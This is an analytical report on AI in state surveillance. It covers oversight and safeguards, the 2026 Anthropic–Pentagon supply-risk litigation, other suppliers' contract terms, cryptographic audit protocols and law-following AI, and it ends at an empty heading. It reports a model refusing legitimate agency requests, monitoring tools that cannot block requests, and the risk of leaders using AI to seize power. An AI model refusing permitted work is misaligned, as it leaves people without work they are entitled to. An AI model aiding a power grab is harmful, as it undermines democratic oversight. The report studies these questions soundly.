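An intelligence agency can't rule a country by itself. It needs a budget from the legislature, data from companies and, if it wants convictions, courts. An agency that uses AI to read intercepted messages still needs all of these. Congress objected to the Total Information Awareness programme and cut its funding, which better software would not have prevented. Forethought replies that a leader could also use AI to weaken other institutions, by targeting opponents, finding loopholes in the law and replacing officials in bodies such as electoral commissions. That would take much longer than automating one agency, so opponents would have time to respond, though they would be in a weaker position if the agency was already watching them.

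Opponents could also use AI to examine government claims or organise a campaign. The authors agree that a small group would find it hard to seize a country if everybody had similar systems. They recommend sharing capabilities with legislators from different parties, auditors and civil society groups. Sharing works better for planning and analysis than for surveillance, because legislators may share a model but can't publish an agency's intercepted data.

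Another objection is that people don't reliably prevent abuse. FBI staff ran the improper searches for protesters and political donors. A well-designed system could refuse such a search every time and record the attempt. Designers could go further and build law-following AI, which refuses unlawful instructions no matter who gives them. A supplier could also refuse to provide a model for certain purposes. Either safeguard would replace some of the resistance that staff used to offer, but would move the decision to someone who writes the rules for many searches at once. If that person gets a rule wrong or removes it, there is no other analyst to question the searches it then allows.

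Refusal by officials also has a democratic drawback. Voters didn't elect Comey to decide which surveillance the president could order, and an official can obstruct a lawful policy simply because he dislikes the government. Refusal is easiest to defend when the official has a legal duty to judge the matter and explains his reasons to a body that can overrule him. Staff who object in secret and slow the work may do some good, but nobody can hold them accountable.

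A leader could also misuse the warning about coups by claiming that rivals are about to seize power through AI and putting his own allies in charge of it. Davidson and his co-authors hope leaders will accept limits on everyone because none of them can know who will be in a position to seize power. This seems optimistic about a president already in office, who has a fairly good idea of who will control the government's systems for the next few years. Davidson and his co-authors concede that a determined leader could remove many of their safeguards. They still expect the safeguards to help, because removing some of them requires other people's consent, and because many leaders might seize power only if an easy opportunity came up.

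### Keeping people who can say no

For military AI, Forethought recommends that no one person control enough systems to stage a coup, and that orders pass through several officials. An intelligence agency could apply the same idea to the few decisions that replace the work of a large staff, such as searching a whole population or giving the system a new purpose. The agency would need officials who know what the system is for, can read its output and can stop it.

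When several officials must approve a search, their independence matters more than their number. Suppose there are three, and each would refuse an improper search with probability 50%. If they judge independently, all three would approve an improper search only one time in eight. If the minister appointed all three and can dismiss them, they may well all approve it, and a single judge who could not lose her job would be a better safeguard.

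## Limits set by the company that supplies the model

A minister can stop buying from a company but can't dismiss it. American agencies get their most capable language models from only a few companies, so one supplier's refusal can matter. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans. The government tried to shut the company out of federal work, and the resulting lawsuits show how much control a supplier has.

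### How a supplier can limit use

Most suppliers start with the contract, which includes a usage policy listing what the customer may not do. If the agency that flagged the nurse had signed a policy against searching residents' records in bulk, the supplier could have ended the contract or sued over the search, provided it found out.

A supplier can also train the model to decline certain requests. The training stays with the model wherever the customer runs it, but the model can judge a request only from its wording and the records provided. A request to summarise a nurse's phone calls looks the same whether a detective is following up a tip or a system has just picked her out of a whole city. If the company trains the model to refuse whenever the purpose is unclear, the model will also refuse a lot of legitimate work.

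The supplier can also refuse to sell the model, either at the start or when the customer wants the next version. Withholding the next version works slowly, because the customer may be able to keep running the copy it has.

### What a supplier can see on a classified network

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests and block some as they arrive. It can lose this ability when the model moves to a classified network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the arrangement for Claude Gov, the version Anthropic makes for national security agencies:

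- Anthropic can't see what Pentagon staff ask the model.
- A monitoring tool gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't block anything.
- Once the Pentagon has installed a version, Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. It can only offer a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before using.

The judge, Rita Lin, concluded that the usage policy was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. She relied on statements by Anthropic's own staff. The government did not dispute those statements, although it had earlier claimed that the company could switch Claude off during a military operation.

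Anthropic would therefore learn of a breach only from someone else, such as a contractor, a journalist or the Pentagon. In the one episode on record, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court file link the episode to Palantir and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation. The Pentagon later cited the executive's question as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

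### How the dispute began

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing them to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and do some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means using weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

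That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff, and asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for either use. He argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

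On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Such a term lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, with no further limits from the supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He said that unless Anthropic accepted all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon keep a company out of its contracts, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later observed that this law is meant for companies essential to national security, not ones that threaten it.

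Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to impose that ban.

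On 3 March Hegseth signed designations under two laws. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers. The main justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who was negotiating with Amodei. The morning after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

### From the lawsuits to the rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review a designation under one of the laws. In California, Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended the other designation and the wider bans while the case continued.

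On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation. The judges compared a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company with judicial management of how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The United States was then fighting Iran. The NSA began using Anthropic's Mythos model around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cites.

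Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the Pentagon's national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
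| Test | Might "an adversary" sabotage or subvert a system? | Might "any person" manipulate a product so that it fails to work? |
| Bad motive by the supplier | Required | Not required |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Refusals by the model | A past problem with the commercial version, which Anthropic fixed | Evidence that Claude might let the military down |
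| Anthropic's lack of access once Claude is installed | Shows that the Pentagon's main fear was unfounded | Not decisive, because Anthropic trains each new version |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | One afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

Both results could be correct, because the statutes differ. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the statute in her case. The findings on motive are harder to reconcile, since both courts were asking why the same officials acted against the same company in the same week.

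Lin relied on the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo listed the company's hostility "through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal, and the Pentagon prepared its justification afterwards. Michael's email about a deal is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage the military.

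The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that it had not caused the exclusion. Some evidence supports this finding too. Amodei had criticised the government's plans for weeks without Anthropic losing any contracts, and Hegseth's ultimatum demanded that the company sign, not that it stop its criticism. But a dispute over one contract term doesn't explain why agencies with no military role had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth tried to cut off Anthropic's private business. Lin's explanation accounts for more of what the government did, though the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion.

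The courts also gave different weight to Claude's refusals. In 2025 Claude had declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Lin noted that the agency was using the commercial version, that Anthropic promptly worked to fix the problem, and that nobody there seemed to think the refusals malicious. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit treated refusals to answer researchers at one agency, apparently the same episode, as support for Hegseth's concern. The episode shows that a model can refuse proper work without anyone intending it, but it is weaker evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic had adapted for national security work.

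### The government's reliability argument

The majority's reasoning applies even if nobody at Anthropic intends sabotage, because the court said the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". If a model that a commander relies on refuses a task in the middle of an operation, people may die whether the refusal was principled or accidental. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that it would not support some uses, and it trains every new version of Claude. Tests before installation can cover only the situations the testers think of, and nobody can predict a large model's future behaviour from its code.

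Anthropic replied that it had no remote switch. The judges answered that the Pentagon can't rely on models "trapped in amber" because it needs new versions, and each one gives the supplier another chance to change how the model behaves. They also accepted that Hegseth could break with Anthropic completely instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. The government told Lin that ordinary purchasing rules would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, where the Pentagon doesn't choose the model.

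Even Lawfare's article, which found serious legal problems with the designation, granted that Claude's reliability was a concern from the government's point of view. An agency would be unwise to depend on a model for analyzing urgent threats if the model might refuse to read an intercept.

The concern about future versions is a good reason not to buy Claude, and Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon was free not to. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit the government could do this without giving the company a damaging supply-risk label. The concern is a weaker reason to single out Anthropic, because the government conceded in California that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque model. It therefore applies to every supplier, including one that builds in a limit without telling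 the customer, whereas Anthropic had at least said which uses it would not allow.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Courts often give a general word at the end of a list a meaning similar to the words before it, so Henderson read "manipulate" as referring to intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract, and she concluded that Congress did not mean to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

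The wording doesn't settle the matter. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, which may suggest that the others don't require malice. But the majority's reading has few obvious limits. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company would be a supply chain risk if it refused to send workers into a war zone without enough protection. A cloud provider that threatened to cut off a customer over unpaid bills might also be one.

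Henderson also said that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Under the majority's reading, a company that trained its model to refuse bulk searches of residents' records could be manipulating the product, even if it announced the limit beforehand. This would put legal pressure on suppliers not to use the one kind of limit that still works when they can't see how an agency uses the model.

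### Where the case stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, 17 former senior national security officials supported the request. They argued that the Pentagon decided first and found its reasons afterwards, and that the ruling would discourage other companies from adopting safeguards, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, Foretek (2026) reported.

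The full court doesn't appear to have decided yet. Such requests usually fail, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling give this one a better chance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

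The designation under the 2018 law stands for now, but how widely it applies is uncertain. In October Steptoe noted that the Pentagon had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly. Lin's ruling removes the other designation and the wider bans. Neither court has required the Pentagon to buy Claude or to honour Anthropic's two limits in future contracts.

### What other suppliers accepted

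Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. The terms it first published allowed use for all lawful purposes and listed the surveillance laws the Pentagon would follow. They also ruled out "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, but only to the extent that those laws did. Critics pointed out that the laws permit a great deal of surveillance, including buying location data from brokers.

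In early March OpenAI said that it would amend the agreement. The new wording barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with purchased personal data. On paper this went further than the law on data purchases, but the clause still began by referring to existing law, so a government lawyer could argue that it added little. The Pentagon also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a further change to the contract, but this left open what terms that change would contain.

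OpenAI said it would run the model only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety software and involve staff with security clearances. Amodei dismissed these arrangements as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. If the arrangements work as OpenAI described, its staff should be able to see more than Anthropic's could. But cleared staff who noticed an improper search would be in the same position as Senator Wyden, knowing about it but forbidden to tell the public.

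Elon Musk's xAI agreed to all lawful uses of its AI in classified work, according to press reports in February. The Information, a technology news site, reported in April that Google had agreed to "any lawful government purpose". Google's contract reportedly includes a clause that the company's AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. A statement of intended use is hard to enforce if the supplier has also agreed not to interfere.

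### Why "lawful" is a moving limit

A contract that allows "any lawful use" gives the supplier no grounds to object to a use the law permits, and government lawyers usually decide first what the law permits. The FBI's filter tools ran for some time before the FISC objected to them. If a language model had powered such a tool, its supplier would have had to prove that the tool broke surveillance law in order to object, without access to the searches or the court's secret opinion.

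The term also expands whenever the law does. In 2024, Congress allowed agencies to search Section 702 data to vet foreign travellers. A supplier bound by such a term would have had to accept the new purpose, whereas one with its own list of excluded uses could at least have demanded to renegotiate.

Supporters of the term can reply that if Congress banned the purchase of location data, the ban would immediately limit what agencies could do with every supplier's model. A company's private list can also stop an agency from doing something that a legislature has openly debated and approved.

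### What counts as mass domestic surveillance

The Pentagon said during the dispute that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal. Anthropic and OpenAI also opposed it. All three could agree because the term "mass surveillance" has no settled legal meaning, and each part of it can be interpreted in different ways.

"Mass" could describe the number of people whose records a system scans or the number it reports. The system that flagged the nurse scanned the records of everyone in a city, but an agency could call this a targeted search because it returned only forty names.

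"Domestic" could refer to where people are, where the agency collected the data, or whom it targeted. An agency could call any search of Section 702 data foreign, because the collection targets foreigners abroad. A ban that protects "Americans" may also leave out a student or worker on a temporary visa.

"Surveillance" could mean only collecting information, or it could also include analysing information an agency already has. American surveillance law is mostly about acquiring communications, so a lawyer could argue that using purchased location records to rank people isn't surveillance. The dispute with Anthropic was close to this, since the Pentagon reportedly wanted Claude to analyse bulk commercial data on Americans.

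Adding "intentional" could also exempt whatever an agency collects incidentally. The table applies three kinds of term to searches from earlier examples. Its answers are readings of the wording, since no court has interpreted these clauses.

| Search | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance | Any lawful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank all residents of a city using purchased location data | Forbidden if scanning counts as surveillance | Probably forbidden if the clause covers purchased data | Probably allowed |
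| Open one American's emails to a foreign target | Probably allowed, because it concerns one person | Depends on whether she or the target is the aim | Allowed if it follows the search rules |
| Look for visa overstayers in merged government files | May be allowed, because overstayers aren't citizens | May be allowed for the same reason | Allowed if the law permits the files to be merged |

A clearer clause would describe the prohibited operation instead of using the word "surveillance". It could forbid using the model to search, link or rank records from any source on more than a stated number of people in the country, unless each person had a documented connection to a specific investigation. An auditor could check compliance against a log. The clause would probably be too strict for some legitimate work, such as looking for a stolen passport number in all border records, so it would need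 listed exceptions. Legislators who want to ban mass surveillance face the same drafting problem.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A supplier that hosts the service itself can do more, as Microsoft showed in 2025. That August, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft, whose terms forbade using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, opened a review. On 25 September it disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

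Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's data, because it respects customers' privacy. It relied on its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, which supported parts of the reporting. An earlier review, which it published in May, had found no evidence that Israel's military had broken Microsoft's terms. The company noticed the problem only after journalists, using leaked documents and inside sources, told it where to look.

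Switching off the service did not delete the recordings. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's European data centre within days of the first article and apparently planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft continued to supply other parts of the Israeli military. It had made the surveillance less convenient and shown that it would enforce its terms, but it could not stop the surveillance. Anthropic had less control over Claude Gov, which it could not have switched off.

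### What a supplier can enforce

A supplier can refuse a contract it dislikes and can withhold new versions of its model. It can train limits into the model, though the customer may reject that version after testing it. If it hosts the model, it can cut off access. On a classified network that it can't see into, it mostly has to trust the agency to follow the usage policy, and it probably doesn't have the evidence it would need to go to court.

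Refusing to supply also protects the public less as the number of suppliers grows. When a programme depends on its staff, one person who talks may be enough to expose it. To stop a purchase, every capable supplier has to refuse. Suppose there are n suppliers and each independently refuses with probability r. Then

chance that the government finds no supplier = rⁿ

If each of five suppliers has an 80% chance of refusing, and they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is about 33%. If fear of punishment lowers each supplier's chance of refusing to 50%, that falls to about 3%. In practice, suppliers don't decide independently, and a public refusal by one might encourage others to refuse. In 2026, though, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its agreement the same day that Anthropic's talks broke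 down.

A supplier's threat to leave is stronger when its model is much better than the rest. The government kept discussing Mythos with Anthropic while defending the designations in court, because no agency wanted to be without a tool that could find flaws in its own systems. But a competitor may catch up, and an agency can do much of the searching and summarising in this report's examples with an ordinary model.

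Anthropic's refusal made the dispute public, so voters and legislators learned that the Pentagon wanted no supplier limits on surveillance. They would not have learned this from a quiet agreement. OpenAI then published and strengthened its own clause under public pressure. Congress could make disclosure less dependent on a company's willingness to fight by requiring agencies to publish the surveillance terms of their AI contracts, including later changes and waivers, while keeping operational details secret.

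## Technical controls built into the system

Engineers can supplement a contract's surveillance terms by building limits into the system, so that an improper search fails or leaves a trace that someone outside the agency can check. Publishing the terms doesn't show whether the agency follows them, and on a classified network the supplier often can't tell.

### Splitting the keys

An agency can encrypt its data and divide the key among several bodies, so that none of them can search it alone. For example, the system that flagged the nurse could be built to run only if the agency, a court and an inspector all agreed.

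A method called secret sharing makes this possible. If the key were a single digit, 7, the engineers could give the agency a random digit, 4, and the court another, 9. The inspector would get 4, the digit that makes the total end in 7, because 4 + 9 + 4 = 17. The agency and the court would learn nothing about the key by combining their digits, because the inspector's digit could be anything. Real keys are far longer but can be split in the same way. In a looser version, any two of the three shares are enough to recover the key, so an absent official can't block urgent work, but two of the bodies can act without the third.

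A search would go like this:

1. The analyst sends the question and the reason for it to all three bodies.
2. Each body checks the request by its own standards and either releases its share or refuses.
3. A secure machine combines the shares, decrypts the data and runs the search.
4. The machine deletes the key and the decrypted data.

Each body then knows, without relying on the agency's word, that nobody has used the encrypted data without its consent. The public learns nothing unless the three bodies publish how often they agreed. The third step is the weak point, because anyone who copies the complete key there can decrypt the data without the bodies' consent.

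To look up one email address, the machine might need to decrypt only a few messages. But to find everyone who has been helping a charity, a language model has to read everything it compares, so the court and the inspector would have to unlock the whole dataset or refuse the search.

### Logs that reveal tampering

A log is tamper-evident if an outsider can tell when someone has changed an old entry. The system builds a chain of codes, calculating each entry's code from the entry itself and the code before it.

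The table uses a toy rule in which each entry's code is the remainder after multiplying the previous code by 31, adding the number of people the search returned, and dividing by 97. The first entry uses 1 as the previous code. In the last column, someone has changed the second entry to hide a search that returned forty people.

| Entry | People returned | Original code | Code after the second entry is changed from 40 to 1 |
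|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 43 | 43 |
| 2 | 40 | 15 | 73 |
| 3 | 5 | 82 | 37 |

An inspector who wrote down only the last code, 82, can recalculate the chain, get 37 and know that somebody altered the log. If the culprit had deleted the second entry instead, the inspector would get 77, which also doesn't match 82.

With this rule, a cheat could easily find other entries that end in 82. Real systems use a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a 256-bit code. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. Programmers have long used such chains to record changes to software.

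The inspector has to keep her code somewhere the agency can't reach, or the agency could rewrite the whole chain and replace her copy. Even then, the agency could rewrite anything it added after she last collected a code, so the system should send her new codes often.

Anyone who holds an earlier code can use the chain to verify that the entries before it haven't changed, but not that they were true or complete. If an analyst looks up a former partner and types a false reason, the log keeps the false reason. Searches made with the FBI's filter tool never reached the log, so they would have left the chain intact.

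### Proofs about sealed court orders

Unlike an inspector with a security clearance, the public can't read the log. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a way for the public to check some facts about surveillance orders without seeing the orders themselves. It deals with ordinary criminal investigations, in which American police get court orders for data held by technology companies. Judges often seal these orders and forbid the company to tell the customer. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had complained that courts forget to lift many seals that were meant to be temporary. Fraud was another concern, because in 2016 a Brooklyn prosecutor was accused of forging judges' signatures to eavesdrop on a love interest.

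The design adds a public ledger, which people can add to but not edit:

1. The judge attaches a random number to the order and runs both through a hash function. She posts the resulting code, called a commitment, with the date on which the seal expires. The code doesn't reveal the order, but she can't replace the order later, because a different one would give a different code.
2. The agency sends its request to the company. It posts a commitment to the request and a zero-knowledge proof, which is a calculation that anyone can check. The proof can show that the email address in the request is the one in the judge's order without revealing the address.
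3. The company hands over the data and posts its own commitment, with a proof that the data matches the order.
4. When the seal expires, the judge publishes the order and the random number. Anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that she issued this order on that date.

The courts can also publish totals without pooling their files. Each judge splits her figure into twelve shares and sends one to each of twelve regional appeals courts, whose servers calculate the total together. The individual figures stay secret as long as at least one server is run honestly and kept secure.

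The system required modest storage and computing time. Each proof was 287 bytes, took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to produce, and took at most about a third of a second to check. Once the shares had arrived, the servers could add up figures from 1,000 judges in less than 20 seconds. More complicated statistics, such as how many judges had issued more than ten orders for Google's data, took tens of minutes in the larger tests. All the tests used invented data, and the researchers simulated the judges on a single computer.

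The public could verify that the agency had asked for the account the judge named, which would expose a forged order. It could not tell whether the judge had good grounds for approving the request. Frankle and colleagues also accept that technology alone can't make people record what really happened. If an agency sends the company a different request from the one it logged, the company can report it. But if the agency and the company collude and post nothing, the ledger shows nothing wrong. To catch this, the researchers propose that a trial judge check the ledger when prosecutors use the data as evidence, but intelligence is rarely used at trial.

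They suggest that the FISC could use the same tools, noting that the court has complained that it has no independent way to check compliance. The tools would need some redesign for Section 702, because individual searches have no court order for a proof to match. The FBI could instead post commitments to the analyst's written reason and the lawyer's approval. Outsiders could then check that every logged search for an American had an approval dated before it, but not whether the reason was adequate.

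### Finding only the overlap

In *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014) tried to limit what the agency itself learns. They started from a case in which the FBI, looking for bank robbers, collected the records of about 150,000 phone users who had been near at least one of three banks when it was robbed. One phone had been at all three. The FBI caught a robber, but it also obtained the records of 149,999 innocent people (USENIX, *Conference Reports*, 2014).

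In the researchers' protocol, several government bodies have to take part, and they learn only which phone numbers appear in every list. It works in five steps:

1. A repository holds the lists with every phone number encrypted under the keys of all the bodies. This encryption includes a random element, so the same number looks different in each list and nobody can spot matches.
2. Each body in turn removes its own layer of encryption and adds a temporary one, which always turns the same number into the same code. The other bodies' layers keep the number hidden.
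3. Once every body has done this, matching numbers have identical codes. The bodies pick out the codes that appear in every list, still without knowing the numbers.
4. If there are far more matches than expected, any of the bodies can delete its temporary key, and nobody can read any of them.
5. Otherwise, they decrypt the matches and nothing else.

The temporary layer works by raising a number m to a secret power a and keeping the remainder after division by a large prime number. A second body does the same with its own secret power b. The order doesn't matter, because

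(mᵃ)ᵇ = (mᵇ)ᵃ

so a number that passes through the bodies in a different order ends up with the same code.

The first version took 116.2 minutes to process 150,000 encrypted numbers. In *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016) cut this to about 10.5 minutes by using better machines and processing many numbers at once. If the time grew in proportion to the data, the same three servers would take about two weeks to process 300 million records, which would be practical for a large agency.

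The 2016 work also covers contact chaining, or finding a suspect's contacts, their contacts and so on. If everyone has 30 contacts, three steps reach 27,000 people, and the researchers' system produced an encrypted list of that size in under two minutes. If the suspect phones a popular pizza restaurant, that one call puts everyone else who recently phoned it two steps away. Keeping the list encrypted until the bodies have compared it with others would spare most of these customers from exposure.

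The protocol would have hidden nearly everyone else in the city, but it would still have returned the nurse's name because the analyst was searching for people on both the contact list and the traveller list. An inspector could have stopped the search if it returned forty matches when they expected five, but would have had no reason to if they expected forty.

The protocol also does not restrict which lists an agency compares. A government could identify the organisers of a strike from phones that were near three union meetings as efficiently as the FBI identified a robber from phones that were near three banks. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) argues that a search that reveals only matches is reasonable only if the government applies it evenhandedly, and that an arrest based on such a search is reasonable only for serious misconduct; those limits have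 to come from law.

### Adoption and its obstacles

No court or intelligence agency seems to have put either of these cryptographic systems into use. When Frankle and colleagues presented theirs, Judge Smith hoped that courts would embrace more public oversight "once this proof of concept becomes reality", according to MIT CSAIL (2018).

In *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*, Feigenbaum and Ford answer objections from other researchers, including several political ones. Some researchers thought agencies would never accept a limit on the number of matches, or would accept one only after setting it so high that they could decrypt everything. Feigenbaum and Ford call this a reasonable description of how surveillance works now but not of how it has to work. They argue that agencies may one day ask for independently vetted tools if courts start to reject evidence from secret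 ones.

Other critics said no agency would pay to reformat and encrypt its data for a protocol that does only one job. Feigenbaum and Ford reply that finding overlaps is a sensible place to start because agencies do it routinely. This reply is less convincing for AI, since agencies buy language models for their ability to do many jobs. The published protocols compare exact identifiers and can't search by meaning or write a paragraph about someone.

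The researchers also heard that officials might cite a narrow protocol as proof that mass surveillance in general is harmless, and they concede that this is a real risk. For example, a minister could tell voters that cryptography protects the innocent while analysts use the protocol only for phone numbers and an ordinary language model for everything else.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Unlike these protocols, law-following AI would judge requests made in ordinary language. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in government should serve their users only within the law. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. A law-following agent would refuse illegal orders and would refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones.

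O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can already read statutes and judgments, whereas earlier writers mostly imagined that programmers would translate a few laws into code. An agent built on such a model, if asked to search a union's phone records, would look up the relevant law, consider whether the search would break it, and then go ahead or refuse. It might consult a human lawyer in a hard case.

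The proposal is aimed especially at governments because legal penalties restrain them less than they restrain companies. Officials often have immunity from lawsuits, and a president can pardon crimes. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, add that AI agents do not fear prison or disgrace and have no conscience by default, so the restraint has to be built into them.

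An analyst can see that a model refused a request, but to confirm for themselves that it refuses, a committee or court would need to test the installed version with carefully disguised requests. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that governments should verify that agents will obey the law, even when instructed to break it, before giving them any power.

### Which law, and who interprets it

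O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to follow a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. For surveillance, this requirement has the same weakness as a contract that permits any lawful use, because neither prevents surveillance that the law allows. A law-following agent would probably still rank a whole city's residents using purchased location data.

The law may also be too narrow because lawmakers wrote it with people in mind. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some acts are harmless when a person does them but damaging at the speed and scale of AI. An officer noticing one nurse's phone calls is quite different from a system examining everyone's. The paper also notes that legal concepts such as intent don't fit AI easily. If a rule forbids only "intentional" surveillance, it isn't clear whose intention counts when a model chose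 whom to watch.

When the law is unclear, someone has to decide how the model will interpret it. Participants at the workshop suggested that an agent could predict how a court would rule. They also asked whether it should follow a law's wording or its purpose. With the FBI's filter tools, for example, a model that followed the statute's phrase "one or more terms" literally might have let an analyst click on the nurse's name and open her emails, while one that followed the rule's purpose would probably have treated the click as a search for her and required a reason.

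Court rulings on surveillance are especially hard to predict because courts have published few decisions on it. Models have improved quickly at legal reasoning. According to the workshop's report, a 2022 model earned no better than a B on law school exams and a 2025 model earned several A+ grades, but these exams test published law.

### When the law is secret

A secret court opinion can be stricter than the public understanding of the law. An agent that knew only public law might keep allowing the filter tools that the FISC reportedly objected to, so the agency would have to give the agent the secret opinion.

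A secret opinion can also be more permissive than the public statutes. Secret Justice Department memos supported the surveillance programme that James Comey refused to renew. An agent that treated those memos as law would have approved the programme, while one that relied on the public statutes would probably have refused. The agency could then have complained that its software was disobeying a lawful order. Whoever chooses which legal texts the agent may read therefore has much control over what it will refuse.

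Accepting secret opinions only from courts would exclude memos written to suit a president, but courts can also secretly approve unlawful programmes. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court secretly approved the bulk phone-records programme, which an appeals court later held unlawful after hearing both sides.

A safer design would let a secret opinion make the agent stricter than public law but never more lenient. This would sometimes block work that a court had properly approved in secret. Officials would have to do that work themselves, and an identifiable person would have to answer for it.

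Cryptography could help a little. Goldwasser and Park, in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, propose using zero-knowledge proofs to show that an agency's recorded actions match a secret ruling without revealing the ruling. They say the scheme could run on Ethereum, an existing public blockchain. Citizens would learn that the agency was obeying the court, but they could not judge whether the court had read the law correctly.

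### Agents that exceed their scope

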